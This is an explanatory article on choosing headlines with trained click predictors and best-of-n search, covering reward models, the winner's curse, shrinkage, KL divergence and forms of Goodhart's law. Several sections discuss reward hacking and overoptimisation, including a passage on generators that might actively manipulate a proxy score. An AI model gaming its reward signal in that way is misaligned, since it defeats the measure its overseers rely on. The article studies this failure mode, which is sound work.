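# Optimising headlines against a learned predictor: how a small search can exploit the score

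## Choosing a headline with a trained predictor

Headline optimisation is the practice of trying several headlines for one article and keeping the one that does best by some measure. The established method is a live A/B test, in which a site randomly shows its readers different versions and compares their responses. The usual measure is click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the headline appeared. Live tests take time and need readers. A trained model can predict the winner in advance for a fraction of a cent, and a language model can write as many candidates as needed, so together they can search over headlines automatically.

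The first step is to collect past headlines and their results, such as clicks or votes. The second is to train a model on that record to score new headlines. This model is the predictor, also called a reward model when its score steers a model that writes text. The third step is to have a generator, usually a language model, write several candidates for a new article, score them all with the predictor, and publish the top scorer. Drawing n candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one is called best-of-n. Some papers call it rejection sampling, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reserves that name for a variant that then trains the generator on the highest-scoring candidates. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole procedure at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, which used it to choose subject lines for its notification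 emails.

The predictor only approximates what the person running the search wants from a headline, so the highest-scoring headline may rank first because of the predictor's errors.

### A title optimiser for Hacker News

In August 2022 Max Woolf, who blogs about data science and machine learning, built a small but complete version of this for his own post titles. He collected about 90,000 titles from the preceding two years of Hacker News, a link-sharing site about computing and start-ups where users vote submissions up, including only those with at least 10 points. He labelled the roughly 27,000 titles that had reached 100 points as good, labelled an equal number of the others as bad, and discarded the rest, which left about 55,000 titles.

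He fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, on these to answer "good" or "bad" when given a title. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples.) He used the second-weakest size of GPT-3, and the training cost $2. The classifier was right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The score was the probability it assigned to "good". Woolf's previous post, "Absurd AI-Generated Professional Food Photography with DALL-E 2", got 29.3%.

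Woolf generated candidates with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. He asked it for six rewrites of a title "optimized for social media virality", ran each through the classifier and sorted them by score. A run cost about two cents. Most rewrites of the food photography title scored above 50%.

Then Woolf tried the tool on the post he was writing about it. His working title scored very badly. The rewrites scored better, but he thought they were clickbait and would probably do poorly on Hacker News. He raised the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, and got more variety, including "How to Create a Blog Post Title Optimizer with GPT-3". He liked that one, although it didn't have the highest score. He added "and Hacker News Data" to the end to disclose where the data came from, and the score fell sharply. He published the post under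 a title that scored 20.8%. It got over 200 points, twice his own threshold for "good".

Results on his older posts were mixed too. Woolf said he would definitely click one top suggestion, although it was misleading. He described another batch as a balance between better titles and clickbait that was not technically misleading. Hackaday, a technology site that covered the project, reported that many suggestions were unsuitable and thought them useful mainly as inspiration. Woolf repeatedly overruled the score. If he had simply used the highest-scoring of the six titles for his own post, he would have published one he rejected as clickbait.

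The 200 points are only weak evidence against the classifier. They come from one post in 2022, and the models involved are long out of date. A title with a 20.8% chance of success should still succeed about one time in five. (If the classifier was well calibrated, the real chance was roughly 10%, because half of its training titles were good, compared with about 30% of the submissions Woolf started from.) Nobody submitted the same post under the top-scoring title, so we can't tell how many points that title would have got. Points also depend on many things besides the title. *Social Media Success Prediction*, an account of a later attempt at the same problem, lists timing, news cycles and who submits the link. The subject may have helped too, since people who read Hacker News may like a post about Hacker News data.

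### Learning from pairs

Woolf's training data also mixes the effect of the title with everything else that affects the score. A title with 300 points and a title with 12 belong to different articles, which different people submitted on different days, and the classifier cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effects of those differences.

A/B tests can distinguish between headlines for the same article. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained predictors on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public record of randomised headline tests run by the American site Upworthy between 2013 and 2015. They compared headlines only when the article, image and lead paragraph were the same, so only the wording varied. In one pair, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a click-through rate of 1.20%, while "Batman has PTSD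 but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had a rate of 0.27%.

The median headline in Jung and An's training data had a click-through rate of 1.0%, and rates this low are noisy. A thousand showings bring about ten clicks, and luck alone can easily make that seven or thirteen. Jung and An therefore kept a pair of headlines only if a significance test showed that two equally attractive headlines would differ by at least that much less than 5% of the time. Zeng and colleagues at Nextdoor used a cruder filter, dropping posts that had gone out in fewer than 300 emails and pairs whose click rates were within 10% of each other. This left about 50,000 examples.

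The usual way to turn such pairs into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two items. Each headline has a score *r*, and the probability that headline A beats headline B depends on the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose that, early in training, a predictor gives the superhero headline 0.4 and the Batman headline 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the formula gives the superhero headline a 31% chance of winning. In the real test, it won. The training procedure computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual winner. The loss here is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. If the two scores had been swapped, the winner would have had a 69% chance and the loss would have been 0.37. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss,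 pair after pair, and the scores gradually come to match what readers clicked.

Lambert points out that only differences in score matter, so scores of 100.4 and 101.2 would give the same 31%. A single score therefore doesn't predict a click rate. The loss also doesn't depend on the size of a win, so a large win like the superhero headline's counts the same as a narrow one. Jung and An tried fitting each headline's share of clicks, and also the raw counts, instead of wins and losses. The versions differed by at most two percentage points in pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the predictor picks the better text.

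Picking a winner requires only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between them. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put texts in the right order, and they propose ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative to Bradley-Terry. Woolf's good-or-bad model is such a classifier, so its form was sound even if its labels were poor. Nextdoor tried one model that gave a yes-or-no output for a single subject line and another that picked the winner from two. The single-line model did slightly better (66.85% against 64.98% at best).

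### Two places where the score can fail

The work on pairs and losses improves only how well the score predicts clicks. Both the score and the clicks are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the publisher is after. The procedure can choose the wrong headline because the score may fail to predict clicks or because clicks may fail to measure the publisher's true goal.

Woolf's optimiser gives a possible example of each failure, with votes in place of clicks. If the 200 points were more than luck, the classifier had missed something about what Hacker News readers vote for. The high score of the misleading title that Woolf would have clicked may have been a good prediction of clicks, and the problem was that the title misdescribed the post.

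The two failures call for different remedies. More A/B tests and a stronger model make the score a more accurate predictor of clicks, but they don't bring clicks any closer to the true goal. They may even do harm, since an accurate click predictor will identify clickbait more reliably than a poor one. Jung and An note that readers may dislike clickbait and still click it. Other measures can have the same problem. OpenAI trains reward models on people's judgments of which answer is better, and concedes that these judgments can also fail to measure what matters.

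The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark, about monetary targets, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated it in general terms in 1997, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, according to McIntyre (2000). Later writers distinguish four forms of the law. One can arise by chance alone, because selection favours lucky errors and the top scorer in any batch therefore tends to be overrated (the winner's curse). When search or training keeps raising the score while progress towards the true goal stalls or reverses, researchers call it overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

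### Selecting candidates or training the generator

How far a proxy can mislead depends partly on how strongly the search optimises for it. Best-of-n leaves the generator unchanged and uses the predictor only to choose which of its headlines readers see. The alternative is to change the generator's weights, usually by reinforcement learning (RL). The generator writes some headlines, the predictor scores them, and an update makes high-scoring wording more likely. After many rounds, the generator can produce headlines that it would almost never have written at the start.

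*Beyond Quality* (2025) describes a system of this kind for advertising headlines. Its developers generated several headlines for each of 10,000 pieces of content, took the top third by click-through rate as good examples and the bottom third as bad ones, and trained a click predictor on the resulting 40,000 pairs. During reinforcement learning, the generator's reward included the predictor's average score for a batch of generated headlines. The generator was also rewarded for variety, for quality based on human labellers' judgments, and for producing enough headlines in a valid format.

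RL is also more sensitive than selection to the size of the predictor's scores. Best-of-n uses only their order, so stretching the top of the scale would not change which headlines it picks. RL trains the generator to raise the average score, so a few wildly overrated headlines can pull the generator towards them.

A variant between the two, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, picks winners with the predictor and then fine-tunes the generator on them. Lambert recommends a control in which the generator trains on randomly chosen candidates. If the predictor's picks do no better than random ones, either the predictor or the batch of candidates is giving no useful signal. Nextdoor tried something close to rejection sampling, fine-tuning a generator on the subject lines that its users had preferred in A/B tests. The reward model rated the new generator's lines at least as high as the old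 rule-based ones (the first few words of the post) in 84% of cases, but most of those lines were identical to the rule-based ones. The rule-based lines had won most of the A/B tests, so the generator had learned to copy them. Zeng and colleagues went back to selecting among lines from an unmodified ChatGPT.

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far a method moves the distribution of texts from the generator's own. Under best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n, and six candidates give about one nat. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically push RL to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach that distance. Best-of-n can also give better results than RL. With WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers beat the RL-trained model, perhaps partly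 because 64 attempts visited many more websites.

That yardstick comes from OpenAI's own reward models on tasks like summarisation, so although it makes a search over six headlines look harmless, a classifier that is right 63% of the time could fail much sooner. A better predictor does not settle the question by itself. Jung and An's models pick the winner in more than 85% of clearly separated Upworthy pairs, but they list using the models as a reward model for generated text as untested.

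## What picking the highest score does

Nextdoor's best predictor of winning subject lines was right about two-thirds of the time. When a publisher uses a predictor like that to pick one headline out of six, part of the winner's high score reflects real appeal and part is luck. A simple statistical model shows how much of each to expect.

In the model, a headline's true appeal is how well it would do in an A/B test with so many readers that chance stopped mattering. (This leaves aside whether clicks are the right goal.) The unit is one standard deviation of appeal among the headlines that the generator might write for the article, and zero is the average candidate. A headline with an appeal of 1 is therefore better than about 84% of the possible candidates. The predictor's score is the appeal plus an error:

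$$S = A + E$$

Both appeal and error follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The error averages zero and has nothing to do with the appeal, so the predictor overrates a headline as often as it underrates it. Here is an invented batch of six:

| Headline | True appeal | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | +2.4 | 2.7 |
| C | −0.5 | +0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
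| E | −1.1 | +1.5 | 0.4 |
| F | −0.4 | −2.3 | −2.7 |

Best-of-6 picks B, a slightly better than average headline whose score is much too high. D is the most appealing, but its score is slightly too low. The scoring errors nearly cancel out across the batch, but the winner's error is large and positive because such an error helps a headline win. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply the term to best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

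### The average size of the effect

Let *r* be the correlation between score and appeal, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one. Appeal has a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of 1/*r*. A weak predictor's scores are more spread out, because they contain more error.

The next ingredient is the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, written *m(n)*. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an integral for the average gap between the largest and smallest draws, and half of that gap is *m(n)*:

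$$m(n) = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ is the bell curve's density and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw falls below *x*. Any of the *n* draws can be the largest, and the other *n* − 1 must then fall below it. The integral has no simple solution, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives its value as 0.56 for two draws, 1.27 for six, 2.34 for 64 and 2.51 for 100. The top score in a batch therefore averages *m(n)*/*r*.

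Only part of that score is appeal. Appeal accounts for a fraction *r*² of the variance in the scores, and with normal distributions the same fraction applies to any single score: headlines that score *s* have an average appeal of *r*²*s*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a general version of this. Multiplying the average top score by that fraction gives the average appeal of the pick:

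$$r^2 \times \frac{m(n)}{r} = r\,m(n)$$

Developers usually report a predictor's accuracy instead of *r*, but in this model one determines the other. Take two candidates and compare their difference in appeal with their difference in score. These two differences also have correlation *r*, and the predictor ranks the pair correctly when they have the same sign. If the appeal difference (in standard units) is *X*, the score difference is proportional to *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)*Y*, where *Y* is an independent normal variable. Plot *X* and *Y* as a point on a plane, and every direction from the origin is equally likely. The two differences have opposite signs only in two wedges of the plane, each with an angle of arccos(*r*). The predictor's error rate is therefore arccos(*r*)/π, which means that

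$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

(The formula also holds for a model that judges single headlines, if "yes" means above average.) Nextdoor's 66.85% corresponds to an *r* of about 0.505. A weaker predictor, with an accuracy of 57%, has an *r* of about 0.22. For six candidates, the model gives these averages:

| Accuracy | *r* | Top score | True appeal of the pick | Chance that the pick beats a new random candidate |
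|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.22 | 5.8 | 0.28 | 58% |
| 66.85% | 0.505 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 68% |
| 100% | 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 86% |

At Nextdoor's accuracy, about a quarter of the top score's lead over the average is appeal and the rest is luck. At 57% accuracy, only about a twentieth is appeal. Suppose the candidates' true click-through rates average 1.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who took the better predictor's top score at face value would expect a rate of about 1.5%, but the headline would get 1.13% on average. With the weaker predictor, they would expect about 2.2% and get 1.06%.

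The last column compares the pick with one more headline from the same generator. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that best-of-n wins this comparison at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, even when the predictor's own scores decide the winner. For six candidates the limit is 86%. When true appeal decides the winner, an imperfect predictor's pick wins less often than this limit, but in this model any predictor with a positive *r* beats choosing at random.

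### More candidates and better predictors

In this model, more search never hurts on average. Suppose a seventh candidate outscores the current pick. Its score probably includes more luck than the current pick's, but its expected appeal, *r*² times the score, is also higher, so switching is the right decision even though it will sometimes replace a better headline with a worse one.

The gains from adding candidates shrink quickly, though. *m(n)* can never exceed √(2 ln *n*), a bound that *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses to show the diminishing returns. Going from six candidates to 100 only doubles the expected appeal. With the Nextdoor figure, it rises from 0.64 to 1.27, and a perfect predictor would reach 1.27 with just six candidates.

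Improving the predictor raises the expected appeal faster than adding candidates does, because the expected appeal is directly proportional to *r*. The 57% predictor would need more than 300 candidates to match what the 66.85% predictor achieves with six.

The gap between the top score and the chosen headline's appeal also grows with the number of candidates, averaging (1/*r* − *r*)*m(n)*. For the 66.85% predictor, it is about 1.9 standard deviations with six candidates and 3.7 with 100. A publisher who judged the system by its top scores would therefore greatly overestimate how much adding candidates improved its picks.

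### What the model assumes

The model treats the candidates as independent draws from one generator, with normally distributed appeal and errors. It also assumes that the errors are unrelated to appeal and equally large, on average, for every candidate. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. The shape of the error distribution matters most in a long search, because the winner comes from the extreme end of the scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when very large errors are common enough, optimising the measure can be counterproductive.

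The predictor's errors can change which headline is picked only if they differ between candidates for the same article. If the predictor overrates every headline about celebrities and the article is about a celebrity, all six scores rise together and the pick stays the same.

The conversion from accuracy to *r* is less reliable, because it assumes that the pairs used to measure accuracy are typical of the candidates. Nextdoor removed pairs with similar click rates from its data. Those pairs are the hardest to rank, so measuring accuracy without them makes *r* too high. Noise in the A/B tests pushes *r* down, because a predictor can pick the better headline and still be marked wrong when the other gets more clicks by chance.

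Six rewrites of one title by a language model may also differ less from each other than the headlines in the training data did. If the candidates had half the usual spread in appeal and the 66.85% predictor's errors stayed the same size, its accuracy on them would drop to 59% and *r* to 0.28. The expected gain from picking the best of six would fall from 0.64 to 0.18 of the original standard deviation. A publisher could therefore gain more from six varied headlines than from a longer list of near-copies.

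### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts face the same problem when they estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average overestimate is also 0.85. With 30 such options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

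The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because luck is then less likely to decide the winner. But it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a correction that traced the published figures to a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the best option wins 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the published 0.22. At a separation of 2, the best option wins 92% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.21, four times the published figure.

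In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that choosing the highest estimate can be the best available decision and still lead to a forecast that is too high. His own work on the problem concerned a series of decisions, each with two options. Someone who makes the best choice at every step and then adds up the estimates will overestimate the total. A publisher who forecast a year's traffic by adding up the top scores for every article would also overestimate it, because the errors are mostly positive and so accumulate instead of cancelling out.

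Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. If the average candidate has value μ and a particular candidate's estimate is *V*, the corrected estimate is

$$v = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\mu, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_{\text{error}}/\sigma_{\text{true}})^2}$$

where the two σ's are the standard deviations of the errors and of the true values. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the headline model, μ is zero and α equals *r*². For the 66.85% predictor α is about 0.255, so the top score of 2.5 shrinks to 0.64, which is the pick's true average appeal. The disappointment has disappeared.

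However, multiplying all six scores by 0.255 doesn't change their order, so the publisher would still pick the same headline. The correction is useful only when the size of the score matters, for example when deciding whether the expected gain justifies replacing an editor's headline.

One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the correction merely produces a new set of estimates, which should suffer from the same curse. Another quoted the paper's answer, which is that the raw estimates are unbiased for a given true value, but the decision-maker knows the estimates and not the true values. The correction, shrinkage, instead calculates the average true value for a given estimate. If that average is right for every estimate, it is also right for the highest one. The calculation relies on assumed averages and spreads, and a bad guess about either can leave some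 of the curse in place or overcorrect for it.

A trained predictor may do some of this shrinking itself, because predictions of noisy click rates are most accurate when they stay close to the average wherever the wording gives little information. A well-calibrated predictor would not produce the exaggerated top score of 2.5, but the headline it picked would still have an average appeal of 0.64, because the pick depends only on the order of the scores.

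### When some scores are less reliable than others

Shrinkage can change the pick when the predictor is more certain about some candidates than others. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, simulated choosing between charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. When the estimates for all 30 charities had errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives, or 25%, too high. The normal-error model predicts an overestimate of 46 lives, or 25%.

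titotal then made half of the charities "speculative", with errors four times as large but true effects no better on average. The highest raw estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Always funding the top-ranked charity from the reliable half would have saved nearly twice as many lives. The shrinkage factor was 0.8 for the reliable charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity needed an estimate four times as high to rank equally. With this correction, the simulation chose a reliable charity 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two groups 75% of the time.

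A headline predictor could have the same problem. Its training data contains thousands of headlines in familiar styles and may contain very few in an unusual one, so its errors on the unusual ones are probably larger. Suppose a familiar headline scores 1 and an odd one scores 3. With titotal's shrinkage factors of 0.8 and 0.2, the corrected scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so the familiar headline ranks higher. This doesn't justify avoiding unusual headlines in general, because their true appeal may also vary more, and the correction depends on the ratio between the spread of true appeal and the spread of the errors.

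Applying the correction is harder in practice, because nobody observes the true values or the errors directly. A publisher with A/B test results can at least estimate both by comparing past scores with past outcomes. titotal points out that the charities with good outcome data tend to be those with little uncertainty already. Headlines have an equivalent problem, because the archive has many results for familiar wording and few for the wording where the predictor most needs correcting.

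### Regressional Goodhart

Researchers who study Goodhart's law call the normal-error case "regressional Goodhart", after regression to the mean. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is related to ability, so the tallest candidates tend to be better than average, but they won't be as good as their height suggests. The paper describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat and suggests a Bayesian remedy, like Smith and Winkler's.

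Gao and colleagues point out that in this model, where independent normal error is the only problem, the true reward always rises with the proxy, though it may rise slowly and lag further and further behind. In their experiments the true reward started to fall, so they conclude that either the noise violated the model's assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law was at work. Khalaf and colleagues likewise list steady improvement as only one of four ways the true reward can respond to a stronger search.

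### How far best-of-n moves the output

The number of candidates is one measure of how strongly a search optimises. KL divergence is another, and for best-of-n there is a short formula for it:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the highest-scoring of *n* candidates gives a distribution of headlines whose KL divergence from the generator's is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is 0.96 nats for six candidates and 3.17 for 64. The formula doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy or on anything about headlines, because best-of-n uses only ranks. A headline's rank *u* is the share of the generator's output that scores lower, and a random headline is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of *n* has a rank below *u* only if all *n* candidates do, which happens with probability *u*ⁿ, so the density of the winner's rank is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average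 logarithm of that density for the winner. This equals log *n* plus *n* − 1 times the average of log *u*, which is −1/*n*.

The numbers are easier to interpret if best-of-n is compared with a simple filter, which keeps drawing until a candidate falls within a chosen set. OpenAI explains that the filter's KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Picking the best of six moves the output as far as keeping only the generator's top 38%, and picking the best of 64 corresponds to keeping about the top 4%.

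The formula also fits the normal-error model well, because *m(n)* stays close to 1.3 times the square root of the KL divergence for *n* between 2 and 100. Both the top score and the pick's appeal therefore rise almost linearly with that square root. Gao and colleagues plot their results against the same square root and find that their proxy scores are roughly linear too. However, they warn against using KL divergence to compare best-of-n with RL, because RL produces a far larger divergence for the same amount of optimisation.

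Beirami and colleagues show that for text the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation works when ranks are continuous, meaning that no two candidates tie and the generator never writes the same text twice. A language model can produce duplicates, which add nothing to the search. In their simplest counterexample, the generator has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. However large *n* becomes, best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, which is a move of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the value given by the formula grows without limit.

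The formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. If no single output has a probability above δ, the true value is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ below the formula's. For six candidates from a generator whose most likely headline has a probability of 0.1%, the true value is therefore at most 0.06 nats below the formula's 0.96. For 64 candidates, the bound is 8 nats, which is uninformative because it exceeds the formula's value of 3.17.

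Headlines are short, and a language model at a low temperature may write the same one repeatedly, so the difference could matter more here than for long answers. If a generator effectively has ten equally likely headlines for an article, no search can move it further than log 10, or 2.30 nats. Beirami and colleagues propose an alternative estimate that accounts for how likely the generator was to write the winning text. If the best of 64 is a headline that the generator writes 5% of the time, their estimate is 2.84 nats instead of 3.17. They have not proved that the average of this estimate never falls below the true value, but it never did in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

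### Testing many values of n with one batch

The normal-error model predicts how appeal should rise with *n*. *WebGPT* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's web-browsing model, describes a way to check this for a real predictor without drawing many new batches for each value of *n*. A researcher can draw one large batch of *N* candidates, measure the true result for each, and work out what best-of-*n* would have picked from every possible subset of size *n*.

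Suppose that a publisher has four headlines and has measured all their click-through rates. In order of score, from lowest to highest, the rates are 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.5% and 1.1%. Four headlines form six pairs. The top-scoring headline wins three of those pairs, the second wins two and the third wins one, so the estimate for best-of-2 is

$$\frac{3(1.1) + 2(1.5) + 1(1.0)}{6} = 1.22\%$$

The same four headlines form four groups of three, which give an estimate of 1.20% for best-of-3. A random pick and the highest-scoring of all four would both get 1.10%. One batch therefore gives an estimate for every *n* from one to four. In this invented case, the benefit of searching peaks at *n* = 2 and disappears by *n* = 4.

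There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the *N* candidates by score and let *R*ᵢ be the true result of the one in position *i*, counting from the lowest. That candidate wins a subset of size *n* only when the other *n* − 1 members all come from the *i* − 1 candidates below it, so the estimate is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,R_i$$

The estimate is right on average for every *n* up to *N*, but it is less reliable when *n* is close to *N*. In the example, the figure for best-of-4 comes from a single headline. Researchers therefore average over many prompts, and a publisher would need to average over many articles. A batch much larger than the largest *n* of interest also helps.

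The method still needs a true result for every candidate, and human judgments are expensive. The WebGPT team replaced people with a second reward model, trained on separate data to make it less likely to share the first model's errors. Its scores predicted human preferences well for up to 64 answers, but the team expected them to become too optimistic with a large enough *n*, as the search also exploited the second model's errors. A publisher could use real A/B tests instead, but would have to show readers the low-scoring headlines too, because records of the winners alone are not enough.

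## When more candidates make the result worse

In the normal-error model, a longer search never hurts. A longer search can do harm only if average appeal falls as the score rises near the top of the scale, where a long search finds its winners. A small group of greatly overrated headlines is enough to cause this.

### A rare exploit

Suppose the predictor wrongly gives a score of 10 to any headline containing one phrase, such as "you need to see this". The phrase puts readers off, so these headlines have a true appeal of −1, worse than about 84% of ordinary candidates. All the other candidates follow the normal-error model with *r* = 0.5, which gives an accuracy of 66.7%, almost the same as Nextdoor's. Even the best of 1,000 ordinary candidates scores about 6.5 on average, so a headline with the phrase almost always wins.

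Let *p* be the share of candidates that contain the phrase. A batch of *n* contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the pick's average appeal is then 0.5 *m(n)*, as before. Otherwise it is −1. Altogether,

$$\text{expected appeal} = (1-p)^n \times 0.5\,m(n) - \left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

The table compares a generator that uses the phrase in one headline in 200 with one that uses it in one in 10.

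| Candidates | Chance of meeting the phrase (1 in 200) | Expected appeal (1 in 200) | Chance of meeting the phrase (1 in 10) | Expected appeal (1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | −0.005 | 10% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.27 | 19% | 0.04 |
| 6 | 3% | 0.59 | 47% | −0.13 |
| 25 | 12% | 0.75 | 93% | −0.86 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.37 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |
| 1,000 | 99% | −0.98 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

When the phrase is rare, six candidates are safe enough. The expected appeal peaks at about 0.75 with 20 to 25 candidates. At that point, one more candidate raises it by about 0.01 through ordinary selection and lowers it by about 0.01 through the risk of containing the phrase. The gain keeps shrinking after that, but every new candidate still has a 1 in 200 chance of containing the phrase, so a search over 64 headlines does no better than a search over six.

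A small search can do harm if exploits are common among the candidates. When one headline in 10 contains the phrase, the highest-scoring of six is worse than a headline picked at random. The most any search can achieve is 0.04, with two or three candidates. The figure of 1 in 10 is invented, but a prompt could plausibly make an exploit that common. Woolf's request for viral titles, for example, encourages stock phrases of this kind.

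Reruns count towards *n*. An editor who dislikes the first six headlines, asks for six more and takes the highest scorer has picked the best of 12. After 17 rounds, it is the best of 102. Rewording the prompt between rounds doesn't reset the count. It can make matters worse if the editor keeps the prompt with the highest scores, because that prompt may also produce the most exploits. Searches for different articles don't add up, because the editor picks a separate winner for each article.

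An accuracy test could easily miss the problem. If one headline in 200 contains the phrase, only about 1% of random pairs include it, and the predictor's accuracy drops from 66.7% to 66.2%. If one headline in 10 contained it, accuracy would be 57%. A publisher would notice that, but only by testing on headlines from the same generator and prompt. If the archive doesn't contain the phrase, a test on archive headlines would still give 66.7%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make the general point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough, because the predictor has to be reliable on the outputs that optimisation favours.

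### Where exploits come from

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The normal-error model is an example of the regressional form. The other three can make a search harmful.

**Extremal Goodhart** happens when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Suppose that headlines with one emotional word did better in a site's A/B tests than headlines with none, and that hardly any of the tested headlines had more than two. A predictor that has learned that more emotional words bring more clicks could give its highest score to a headline with five, which readers would take for spam. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that the change can be sharp and therefore hard to anticipate.

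According to *Embedded Agency*, typical outputs avoid the problem and "optimizing too hard" causes it. That is reassuring only if the generator's typical headlines resemble those the predictor learned from, and a modern language model may not write like Upworthy's editors in 2013. Picking the best of six moves the output less than one nat from the generator's distribution, but that figure doesn't include the distance between the generator and the archive. If the prompt leads the generator to put five emotional words in a typical headline, even a single candidate can be outside the range where the predictor works.

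**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but not because the proxy causes the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) says that "intervening on one may fail to impact the other". For example, Hacker News users add the year to the titles of old articles, which people presumably resubmit because they think they are good. A predictor trained on votes might learn to reward a year in brackets. Adding "(2016)" to a new post would then raise its predicted score without making the post more interesting.

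A/B tests prevent this mistake because every version of the headline belongs to the same article. But they randomise whole headlines, not features of the wording. If the editors who wrote longer headlines also put more facts in them, longer headlines would tend to win, and the predictor might learn to give higher scores for length instead of facts. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for reward models, in which informative answers tend to be long and the model learns to reward length. Selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, with some of the selection wasted on a useless feature. Selecting for the feature makes headlines worse only if the feature itself is harmful, for example if padding makes them dull.

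**Adversarial Goodhart** requires someone to game the proxy. Suppose a site pays freelancers a bonus for headlines that score above 5. They try different wordings, discover that "you need to see this" raises the score, and put it in everything they submit. The share of headlines that exploit the predictor rises from one in 200 to nearly all, so the number of candidates searched no longer matters.

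Plain best-of-*n* has no such adversary, because the generator gets no feedback from the scores. Developers add that feedback when they train the generator on the scores or paste past top-scoring headlines into its prompt as examples. Gao and colleagues used "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this. They warned that their results might not hold for more capable models, and current generators are far more capable.

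### Very large errors

In the example, the exploit depends on a particular phrase. Errors that follow no pattern can also spoil a long search if very large ones are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this happens. As in the normal-error model, their score is true appeal plus an error. They keep only the candidates that score above a cutoff and examine how average appeal changes as the cutoff rises.

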